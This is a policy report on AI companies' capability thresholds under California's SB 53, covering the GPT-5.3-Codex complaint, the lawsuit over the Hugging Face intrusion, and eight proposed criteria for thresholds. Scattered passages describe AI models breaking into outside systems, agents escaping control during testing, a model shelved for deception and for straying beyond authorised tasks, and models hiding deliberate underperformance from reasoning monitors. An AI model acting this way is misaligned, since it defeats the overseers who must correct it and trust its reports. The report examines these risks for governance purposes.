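A company could comply with SB 53 by publishing a threshold so high that no model will reach it for a decade, or so vague that nobody could tell when a model had reached it. The attorney general can penalise a company for having no threshold or for ignoring the one it has, but the law sets no standard for judging whether a threshold is good enough. METR (2025) wrote a template framework based mainly on the EU Code and partly on SB 53. METR warned that the template might not be fully compliant and said it did not believe the template "reduces risks to acceptable levels".

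The American penalties are also small. One million dollars is at most 0.2 percent of the annual revenue of any company that SB 53 covers, while the European maximum is at least 3 percent. New York's penalties were ten times as high, at $10 million and $30 million, before the state amended the act, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

There is a good argument for leaving the thresholds to the companies for now. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, argues that acting too early could entrench ineffective rules, and that companies hold much of the relevant expertise. It says the law's main purpose is to produce evidence for better policies later, and it treats the level of detail in a framework as a choice California still has to make. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by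 the American advocacy group ARI, objects that the state has no systematic way to verify compliance and must rely on the press, whistleblowers and its own suspicions. Verification is even harder when a framework doesn't specify what would count as a breach.

### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public dispute under SB 53 began five days after OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex on 5 February 2026. This was the first model OpenAI treated as High for hacking, which it did as a precaution. The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of failing to follow its own framework. Nolan (2026) reported both sides in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*.

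For a model rated High in cybersecurity, OpenAI's framework required safeguards against people misusing it and safeguards against the model itself deceiving its developers, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do. The Midas Project said that OpenAI did not appear to have the second kind in place at release.

OpenAI replied that the Midas Project had misread the framework, but also called the wording "ambiguous". It had tried to clarify it in the model's system card, writing that the extra safeguards were necessary only when a model had High hacking ability "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI said GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown such autonomy in proxy evaluations, and that its experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, agreed.

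The Midas Project answered that OpenAI could not be sure of this, because an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing long tasks on its own. It added that if the rule was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode, who had read the documents, wrote that the rule "doesn't look ambiguous to me".

These readings would require the state to prove different things. On the Midas Project's reading, the state would need to show that OpenAI had rated the model High and lacked the safeguards. The rating is hardly in doubt, since OpenAI wrote in the system card that it was "activating the associated safeguards" for High. On OpenAI's reading, the state would also need to show that the model had long-range autonomy, which would be very hard to prove because OpenAI concedes that it has no definitive way to measure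 it.

OpenAI's framework would have avoided much of this problem if it had treated doubt about autonomy as crossing the threshold, as Anthropic's 2025 policy did for its own thresholds. The lack of a good test would then have been a reason to apply the safeguards.

SB 53 excuses a false statement about compliance if the statement was reasonable and made in good faith, but this exception does not cover a failure to comply. A court that accepted the Midas Project's reading could therefore find that OpenAI violated the law even if the company acted in good faith, though the size of the penalty depends on the severity of the violation.

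The attorney general's office would not confirm or deny an investigation, and no ruling or penalty over GPT-5.3-Codex has become public. So no court has decided whether to interpret an ambiguous framework in the company's favour.

### Which promises a regulator could enforce

In May 2026 OpenAI named its Frontier Governance Framework as the document that SB 53 requires. It kept its older Preparedness Framework for practices that go "beyond current legal requirements". The promise to halt development of a Critical model appears only in the older document, so it may not have been legally binding when Astra reached Critical in September. A regulator could still argue that both documents form the required framework, because OpenAI wrote that they "together describe" its practices. SB 53's ban on misleading statements could also apply to either document.

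*OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Nolan and Forlini, 2026) reports a second accusation that The Midas Project made that month. OpenAI had not published risk tiers for the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra, though its new framework has tiers for hacking, weapons and loss of control. OpenAI said it was "confident" in its compliance and that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach.

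For hacking and biological weapons, that is a fairly good defence, because the upper tiers match the High and Critical thresholds almost word for word. It is weak for loss of control, where the second tier requires a model to match an expert on long, complex tasks and reliably evade detection, including by monitors that read its reasoning. OpenAI had published results from tests of how well Astra could hide deliberate underperformance from such a monitor, but it did not publish a conclusion about whether Astra had reached the tier.

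This accusation is much easier to check than the February one because anyone can read a system card and see whether it assigns a tier. The remaining legal dispute is whether the Preparedness results satisfy the duty to summarise assessments made under the newer framework.

The claim at the other extreme is that OpenAI's models had already reached Critical when they broke into Hugging Face in July. Calvin told Fortune (2026) that the model involved "looks awfully like" it met the definition, and Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, thought a "plain reading" supported this. OpenAI never rated those models Critical. To prove it wrong on the first part of the definition, a regulator would have to show that the models could attack "many" hardened critical systems, but the incident involved only OpenAI's own infrastructure and one other company.

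California acted on the Hugging Face intrusion, but apparently not by enforcing a threshold. Pho (2026) reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the law, SB 53, did not cover the intrusion. Most of the incidents that companies must report under SB 53 involve death, injury or harm from a catastrophic risk. The attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) lists claims of public nuisance and violations of the state's Unfair Competition Law. Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safety practices and disclosed only 27 of more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing. In *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026), OpenAI's spokesman said that the suit singles the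 company out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified.

Under the Unfair Competition Law, the state is seeking $2,500 per violation from each of two OpenAI entities. It would need to prove 200 violations against each to reach $1 million, the maximum fine for a single breach of SB 53. But the state is also asking the court to order OpenAI to change its practices and surrender profits, while SB 53's penalty clause provides only for fines. The Unfair Competition Law may therefore give the state more power over how OpenAI tests its models, and it doesn't require the state to prove that a model crossed any threshold.

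### The incentive to promise less

Johnston described SB 53's minimum requirement in February as "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice", communicate honestly about it, and change it when necessary without violating it. His description implies that the law could encourage looser thresholds, though he did not argue this himself. A company risks a fine if it promises to act when a model scores 50 percent and then doesn't, so it has a reason to promise only an "overall judgment", a promise it could hardly break.

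Some companies have moved in that direction since SB 53 took effect. Anthropic turned several commitments into recommendations in February 2026, and xAI replaced its two numerical limits with an overall judgement in June. The timing is weak evidence that the law caused either change. Anthropic gave other reasons, and it had been loosening parts of its policy since 2024.

Companies also have incentives in the other direction. A company that follows a precise rule can easily prove that it complied, whereas OpenAI had to publicly defend its reading of an ambiguous one. SB 53 also requires a company to publish and justify any material change to its framework within 30 days, but the company can release a model under a new threshold before it publishes the change.

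In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had once opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). Adding the EU Code's conditions to the law would make it harder for companies to comply by setting an unreachable threshold. The state could also require companies to publish the test result that would count as crossing a threshold, and to treat a model as having crossed it if they cannot rule that out. Under those two rules, the outcome of the February dispute would have depended mainly on a published score.

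## How the cases compare, and criteria for judging whether a threshold can be reached

Between May 2025 and November 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta treated models as having reached capability thresholds, and made those decisions in different ways. The table compares six of these decisions with three thresholds that no company has declared crossed.

| Threshold and model | Wording | Published cut-off | How the company decided | Warning time | Consequence |
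|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, weapons: Claude Opus 4 | "Significantly help" people with basic training | For most tests | Could not rule it out | About three months, inside the company | ASL-3 safeguards |
| OpenAI, High for biology: ChatGPT agent | "Meaningful" help for novices | For all four current tests | Precaution, without definitive evidence | Three months after finding no severe risk | Safeguards against misuse |
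| OpenAI, High for hacking: GPT-5.3-Codex | Removes "bottlenecks" to larger attacks | Three tests, values unpublished | Passed all three; could not rule it out | Eight weeks, in public | Monitoring and identity checks |
| Meta, High for hacking: Muse Spark 1.1 | "Could substantially contribute" to a catastrophe | One full attack in ten attempts, no alerts | Could not rule it out | Three months after a lower rating | Release with safeguards |
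| OpenAI, Critical for hacking: GPT-6 Astra | New exploits for "many hardened" systems | None | Expert trials and benchmarks | 25 days from "cannot rule out" to "meets" | Slower development, later release |
| OpenAI, High for self-improvement: GPT-6.2 Astra | As useful as an assistant for every researcher | Mentioned in September, without a value | Overall assessment | 75 days after rating its predecessor below | Strong security, already in place |
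| OpenAI, Critical for biology: not reached | New threats, or full automation | For all four tests | All scores fell short | Planning has begun | Halt to development |
| Google, critical level for hacking: not reached | "Sufficient uplift" to add severe harm | None | Experts' reading of test results | Alert first reached in spring 2025 | Safety case before public release |
| Anthropic, automated research: not declared | Double the usual pace of progress | A factor of 2, with no named measure | Judgement: "not yet by a factor of 2" | No forecast | Mainly outside review |

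None of these cases was decided by a score passing a published cut-off. Meta came closest with Muse Spark 1.1, but it concluded only that it could not rule out High.

OpenAI worded its ratings most firmly where it had published the least. It initially called its biological rating a precaution, but it wrote that models "meet" the Critical threshold for hacking and the High threshold for self-improvement. The firm wording is easy to defend for hacking, because a working attack on a real browser is convincing even without a cut-off. No comparable evidence supports the self-improvement rating, so outsiders have to trust OpenAI.

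### Acts and effects

The clearest finding in the table is that Astra broke into a browser, an act OpenAI's experts watched. Thresholds for biological uplift and automated research describe effects on people and on a whole field, which take much longer to measure than a single act.

Putting a number in the definition doesn't solve this problem. The Future of Life Institute compared the 2025 frameworks and found that nearly all of Anthropic's and OpenAI's thresholds were qualitative. The exceptions were each company's top threshold for AI research, which specified how fast progress had to be. These thresholds had the most exact definitions but were among the hardest to test. OpenAI's Critical threshold for hacking led to a confident decision even though its definition uses the vague word "many".

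There is still a good argument for defining thresholds by effects, because effects are what cause harm. But a company that does this may find out too late that it needed safeguards, whereas defining thresholds by acts will sometimes lead it to add unnecessary ones. A company could use both, with an act as the early trigger. Anthropic writes in its policy that it may be sensible to add earlier or easier-to-measure thresholds for automated research, with milder consequences, but it has not added any.

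The companies' public warnings have been uneven. In December 2025, OpenAI's *GPT-5.2-Codex System Card* predicted that models would cross the High threshold for hacking "in the near future". OpenAI made no such forecast for the Critical threshold before August 2026, when it had already built the model in question.

### Models held back without a threshold

Some of the most costly decisions of 2026 involved no capability threshold. For example, Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview only to a limited group of users because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The company's policy had no threshold for hacking at the time and still doesn't.

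OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, according to a September 2026 Reuters report. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model showed more deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks. A capability threshold can't detect this kind of fault, because the fault lies in what a model tends to do, and a weaker model could have it too.

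On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive announced that the company would delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the delay was meant to improve security and alignment and that no incident had prompted it. Anthropic also paused general releases of new frontier models until its misuse filters improved. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days.

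In all three cases, companies held models back without a threshold requiring it. This shows that a company can respond to a danger its framework doesn't cover, which is valuable, but it doesn't make thresholds unnecessary. Nobody outside the companies could have predicted these decisions, and nobody would have had grounds to complain if the companies had decided otherwise. A voluntary delay is also easiest for a company that can afford it.

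The GPT-6.1 case suggests a different kind of threshold, based on behaviour. OpenAI already makes its models pass alignment tests before staff can use them widely. A model fails these tests by doing something that testers can observe, so a threshold based on them is easier to trigger than one based on research speed, provided that the model behaves in tests as it does elsewhere.

### Whether to fix the tests in advance

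Anthropic stopped naming its tests in advance in 2024, arguing that fixed tests can miss new risks, trigger too early and go out of date. It had also found that testing every three months led its teams to run evaluations often instead of improving them, so it lengthened the interval to six months. In July 2026 it still said it could not give "highly specific advance detail" about which evaluations would determine whether a model had passed a threshold.

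OpenAI's experience supports much of this. By September 2026, models had saturated two of the three tests behind its first High rating for hacking (the capture-the-flag contests and CVE-Bench), and OpenAI had retired both. It had also dropped tests in other fields because they were faulty. A company bound to these tests would have had to keep acting on results it no longer believed. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), writing from outside the companies in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that the abilities that matter for automating AI research are also becoming harder to measure as they improve.

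However, a company that chooses its tests after seeing a model can pick the ones that make a release look reasonable, without anybody being dishonest. Staff who have worked on a model for months will find it natural to attribute a high score to contamination and to accept a low score as it stands. Anthropic acknowledges part of this problem, writing that flexibility "creates a challenge" because developers may have very different views of what good risk assessment is. In the long term, it proposes that outside bodies decide whose safety arguments are adequate. Until such bodies have that power, flexibility mostly leaves the company to assess its own work.

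The two sides are partly arguing about how long a test should stay fixed. Anthropic's objections are strong against naming a test in a policy that will last for years, but much weaker against naming the tests and cut-offs for the next model a few weeks before testing begins. Tests rarely go out of date that quickly. If one turns out to be broken, the company can publish the result, explain the fault and say what it used instead. Medical researchers similarly register a trial's main outcome before the trial starts.

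A company that replaces a test can also run the old and new versions on the same model, so that readers can see whether the change affected the verdict. OpenAI did this with the two biological tests it retired in September.

Saturated and contaminated tests both give scores that are too high, so a company that must act on those scores will add some safeguards it doesn't need. This does little harm at levels where the safeguards already exist, so it would be reasonable to let experts raise a rating on judgement alone but require them to publish a reason for lowering one. The argument is weaker for OpenAI's Critical thresholds, where a false alarm is supposed to halt development.

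### Earlier proposals

*A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024) proposes six future "tripwires", or abilities that trigger the need for stronger safeguards, that could deserve preparation and commitments before any model has them. Karnofsky's Carnegie Endowment primer on if-then commitments gives a reason not to set tripwires as low as possible: models that don't pose a risk should not need difficult and costly protections. A company that sets its thresholds far too low will probably come under pressure to ignore them.

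METR's *Pre-Frontier Safety Framework* arranges thresholds in stages. A developer first watches for a threshold of general capability, then for "pre-hazard" thresholds in particular fields, and finally for the hazardous capabilities themselves, with an early warning protocol. A company well behind the leaders can therefore postpone expensive specialist tests until its models are capable enough to need them.

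In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) describe a risk threshold as a limit on acceptable risk, for example a yearly probability of a given number of deaths. They consider this more principled than a capability threshold, because a capability matters only for the harm it could lead to. But they think estimates of AI risk are still too unreliable for companies to base decisions on directly, so they recommend using risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, then relying mainly on the capability thresholds.

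A calculation illustrates both halves of their argument. Suppose a company will accept at most one extra successful attack per century, and believes that 20 people a year would attempt one with its model's help. The model may then raise each person's chance of success by at most 0.05 percentage points (0.01 ÷ 20). If only two people a year would try, the limit is 0.5 points. The company can use this method to set a limit, but the limit changes tenfold depending on how many people would try, which nobody knows, and a trial the size of Active Site's could not detect an effect as small as 0.05 or 0.5 points. The Frontier Model Forum similarly notes that risk estimates in nuclear engineering often draw on component failure records, while estimates for AI usually come from expert opinion.

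*A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) proposes seven criteria with 21 indicators and grades from A to F. The criteria include whether a framework would work if a company followed it, whether the company is likely to follow it, and whether outsiders can check. The later assessment of twelve companies' frameworks used percentages. Such rubrics help compare companies, but they grade a whole framework at once, and a good framework can contain a threshold that no test could trigger.

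Stein-Perlman's main complaint in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (2025) was that companies report test results that often look strong, then conclude that the model is safe without explaining why. He also argued that companies elicit too little from their models and share too little for outsiders to judge how much this matters. OpenAI has since published cut-offs for biology, which partly answers the first complaint because readers can see what score OpenAI would have found worrying.

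### Eight criteria

The following criteria are original to this report but draw on the proposals above. Criteria 1 to 3 concern precision, criterion 4 concerns distance, and the other four concern whether the company would declare a crossing and act on it.

1. A testable definition. The threshold should describe something that testers could watch a model do, or watch people do with its help. Words such as "significantly" are acceptable if the company also gives an example of a result that would count.

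2. A cut-off stated beforehand. The company should publish the score that would lead it to act before it tests the model. If publishing the score would help attackers, it can give the score to a regulator or an outside reviewer.

3. A test able to register a crossing. The scale has to extend past the cut-off, which Anthropic's uplift trial failed to do for its upper bound of 5×. The test also needs enough questions or participants to distinguish a model at the cut-off from one somewhat below it. A model might also underperform on purpose, in which case a low score would prove little.

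4. Distance measured against the time safeguards need. If the safeguards take six months to build, the company needs to expect a crossing at least six months ahead, or be willing to hold the model back.

5. A default when results are unclear. The company should say in advance whether doubt counts as a crossing. Most results so far have been unclear, so this rule often decides the outcome.

6. Limits on moving the line. A company may have good reasons to change a threshold or a cut-off. It should publish the old and new versions with its reasons, and apply the old one to any model it has already tested.

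7. Outside checking. Somebody independent should see enough evidence to disagree with the company, and be free to say so in public.

8. A stated consequence. The company should say what it will do after a crossing, in enough detail for outsiders to tell whether it has done it. The consequence should also add something to what the company already does.

Outsiders can review a company's evidence, as METR did at Anthropic, or run their own tests. *Introducing RSI Bench* (Yi and Gosai, 2026) describes a new test of the second kind, from Scale AI. About 60 researchers wrote 45 tasks in AI research, and a model's score is the share of the gap it closes between a working baseline and the best possible result. For example, if the baseline solves 11 percent of problems and the model solves 74 percent, its score is 71 percent. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 29.7 percent, the highest of 13 models, while GPT-6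 Astra scored between 25 and 26 percent.

OpenAI's High threshold for self-improvement lies between these two models, which are about four points apart on Scale's test, a small difference for a change of rating. This doesn't show that the rating was wrong, because the test measures how well a model does research alone, while OpenAI's threshold concerns how much a model helps a researcher. The test does let outsiders compare the models without relying on OpenAI's figures.

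### Thirty-two bugs out of 41

GPT-6 Astra solved 32 of OpenAI's 41 research bugs, which was below the undisclosed cut-off for High. Whatever the cut-off was, 41 bugs may not be enough to meet criterion 3.

Suppose the bugs are a random sample of those that OpenAI's researchers meet in their work. A standard formula, the Wilson interval, gives the range of true success rates that fit the result:

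(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

Here p is 32/41, n is 41, and z is 1.96 for a 95 percent interval. The result is roughly 63 to 88 percent, or 26 to 36 bugs.

A cut-off between 33 and 36 bugs would fall inside this range, so the test could not show which side of it the model was on. If the cut-off was 35 bugs, for example, a model with a true success rate of 85 percent would solve 32 or fewer about 15 percent of the time. With this score, a company could have ruled out High with 95 percent confidence only if the cut-off was 37 or more.

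Narrowing the margin to about 7 points on either side would take around 135 bugs. Running the model several times on the same 41 bugs would reduce the effect of luck between runs, but it would not help if those bugs happened to be unusually easy or hard. The interval also assumes that the bugs are independent, so the true uncertainty is larger if several have the same cause.

OpenAI probably can't collect 135 good bugs quickly, but it could state a margin. With a cut-off of 35 bugs, it might treat any model that solves 31 or more as possibly High and test it further. That would produce more false alarms, but it would reflect what a test of this size can measure.

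### Generations left before a cut-off

For criterion 4, a company needs some estimate of when a model will reach the cut-off. The simplest method divides the remaining gap by the gain from one model generation to the next:

generations left = (cut-off − latest score) ÷ (latest score − previous score)

OpenAI's SHP2 test, one of its four biological tests for Critical, has a cut-off of 0.60. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.30, and GPT-6 Astra, released eight weeks later, scored 0.40. If each new generation arrives eight weeks after the last and scores 0.10 higher, the second model after Astra would reach the cut-off 16 weeks after Astra's release, in late December 2026.

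Small changes in the inputs change the estimate greatly. The version of Astra without refusals scored 0.35, which gives five generations, or June 2027. If each score could be off by 0.05, the answer ranges from less than one generation to never. On the test about virus shells, Astra scored slightly lower than Sol, so the formula gives no date. Mowshowitz also saw only small net progress on the Critical tests in November, which suggests that the SHP2 gain was not the start of a steady rise.

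Straight-line forecasts can also give too late a date. On Irregular's test of long hacking scenarios, GPT-5.3-Codex solved nothing in February 2026, and Sol succeeded 27 percent of the time in July. A straight line through those two results predicts about 37 percent for Astra in September. Astra scored 59 percent, so its gain over Sol was about three times the predicted gain. Irregular may have changed the challenges in the meantime, but a jump like this is plausible for tasks with many steps.

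The estimate also predicts when a model will reach a certain score, not when it will have a dangerous ability. Even a rough estimate is better than none, because OpenAI can compare it with the time needed to build safeguards. OpenAI has begun to prepare for the Critical threshold in biology. It is developing four threat scenarios, has held a two-day workshop with 25 scientific and biosecurity leaders, and has extended its list of possible safeguards. If those safeguards take six months to build, they would be ready for a crossing after 40 weeks but not for one after 16. With that much uncertainty, OpenAI should plan for the earlier date, since starting too early mainly costs money.

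### Five thresholds scored

The table applies the criteria to five thresholds. "Partly" covers a wide range, and other people could reasonably score several entries one step higher or lower.

| Criterion | Anthropic, weapons (2025) | OpenAI, Critical for biology | OpenAI, Critical for hacking | Google, critical level for hacking | Anthropic, automated research (July 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
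| 1. Testable definition | Partly | Partly | Yes | Partly | Partly |
| 2. Cut-off stated beforehand | Partly | Yes | No | No | Partly |
| 3. Test able to register a crossing | No | No | Yes | Partly | Partly |
| 4. Distance against safeguard time | Yes | Partly | No | Partly | No |
| 5. Default when unclear | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly | No |
| 6. Limits on moving the line | Partly | Partly | Partly | No | Partly |
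| 7. Outside checking | Partly | Partly | Partly | No | Yes |
| 8. Stated consequence | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly |

Adding up the columns would be misleading, because some criteria can make up for others. Anthropic's 2025 weapons threshold had no test that could show a crossing, but it triggered because doubt counted as a crossing. OpenAI's Critical threshold for hacking also triggered, despite having no published cut-off, because testers could observe the ability directly. To trigger, a threshold seems to need either a rule that treats doubt as a crossing or a direct test of the ability, and the other criteria mostly affect whether it triggers in time and whether anyone can check.

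OpenAI's Critical threshold for biology scores well against the criteria, but its four tests can't confirm that a model has the dangerous ability, and OpenAI's framework doesn't require the company to treat the threshold as crossed when it is in doubt. OpenAI slowed down in August when it could not rule out Critical capability in hacking, so the "partly" rating for criterion 5 is based more on what the company has done than on what it has promised.

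For automated research, Anthropic gets the only "yes" for outside checking, because METR worked inside the company. This openness is impressive, but it did not change the rating. Anthropic also limits its own freedom to change the wording. Its board must approve changes, and the company must publish each new version by the day it takes effect and record the differences. But it still rewrote this threshold three times between February and July 2026, so "partly" may be a generous rating for its limits on rewording.

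Google's column is the weakest, but some of it would be easy to improve. Google could meet criterion 2 by publishing what score on its 13 simulated attacks would count as reaching the critical level.
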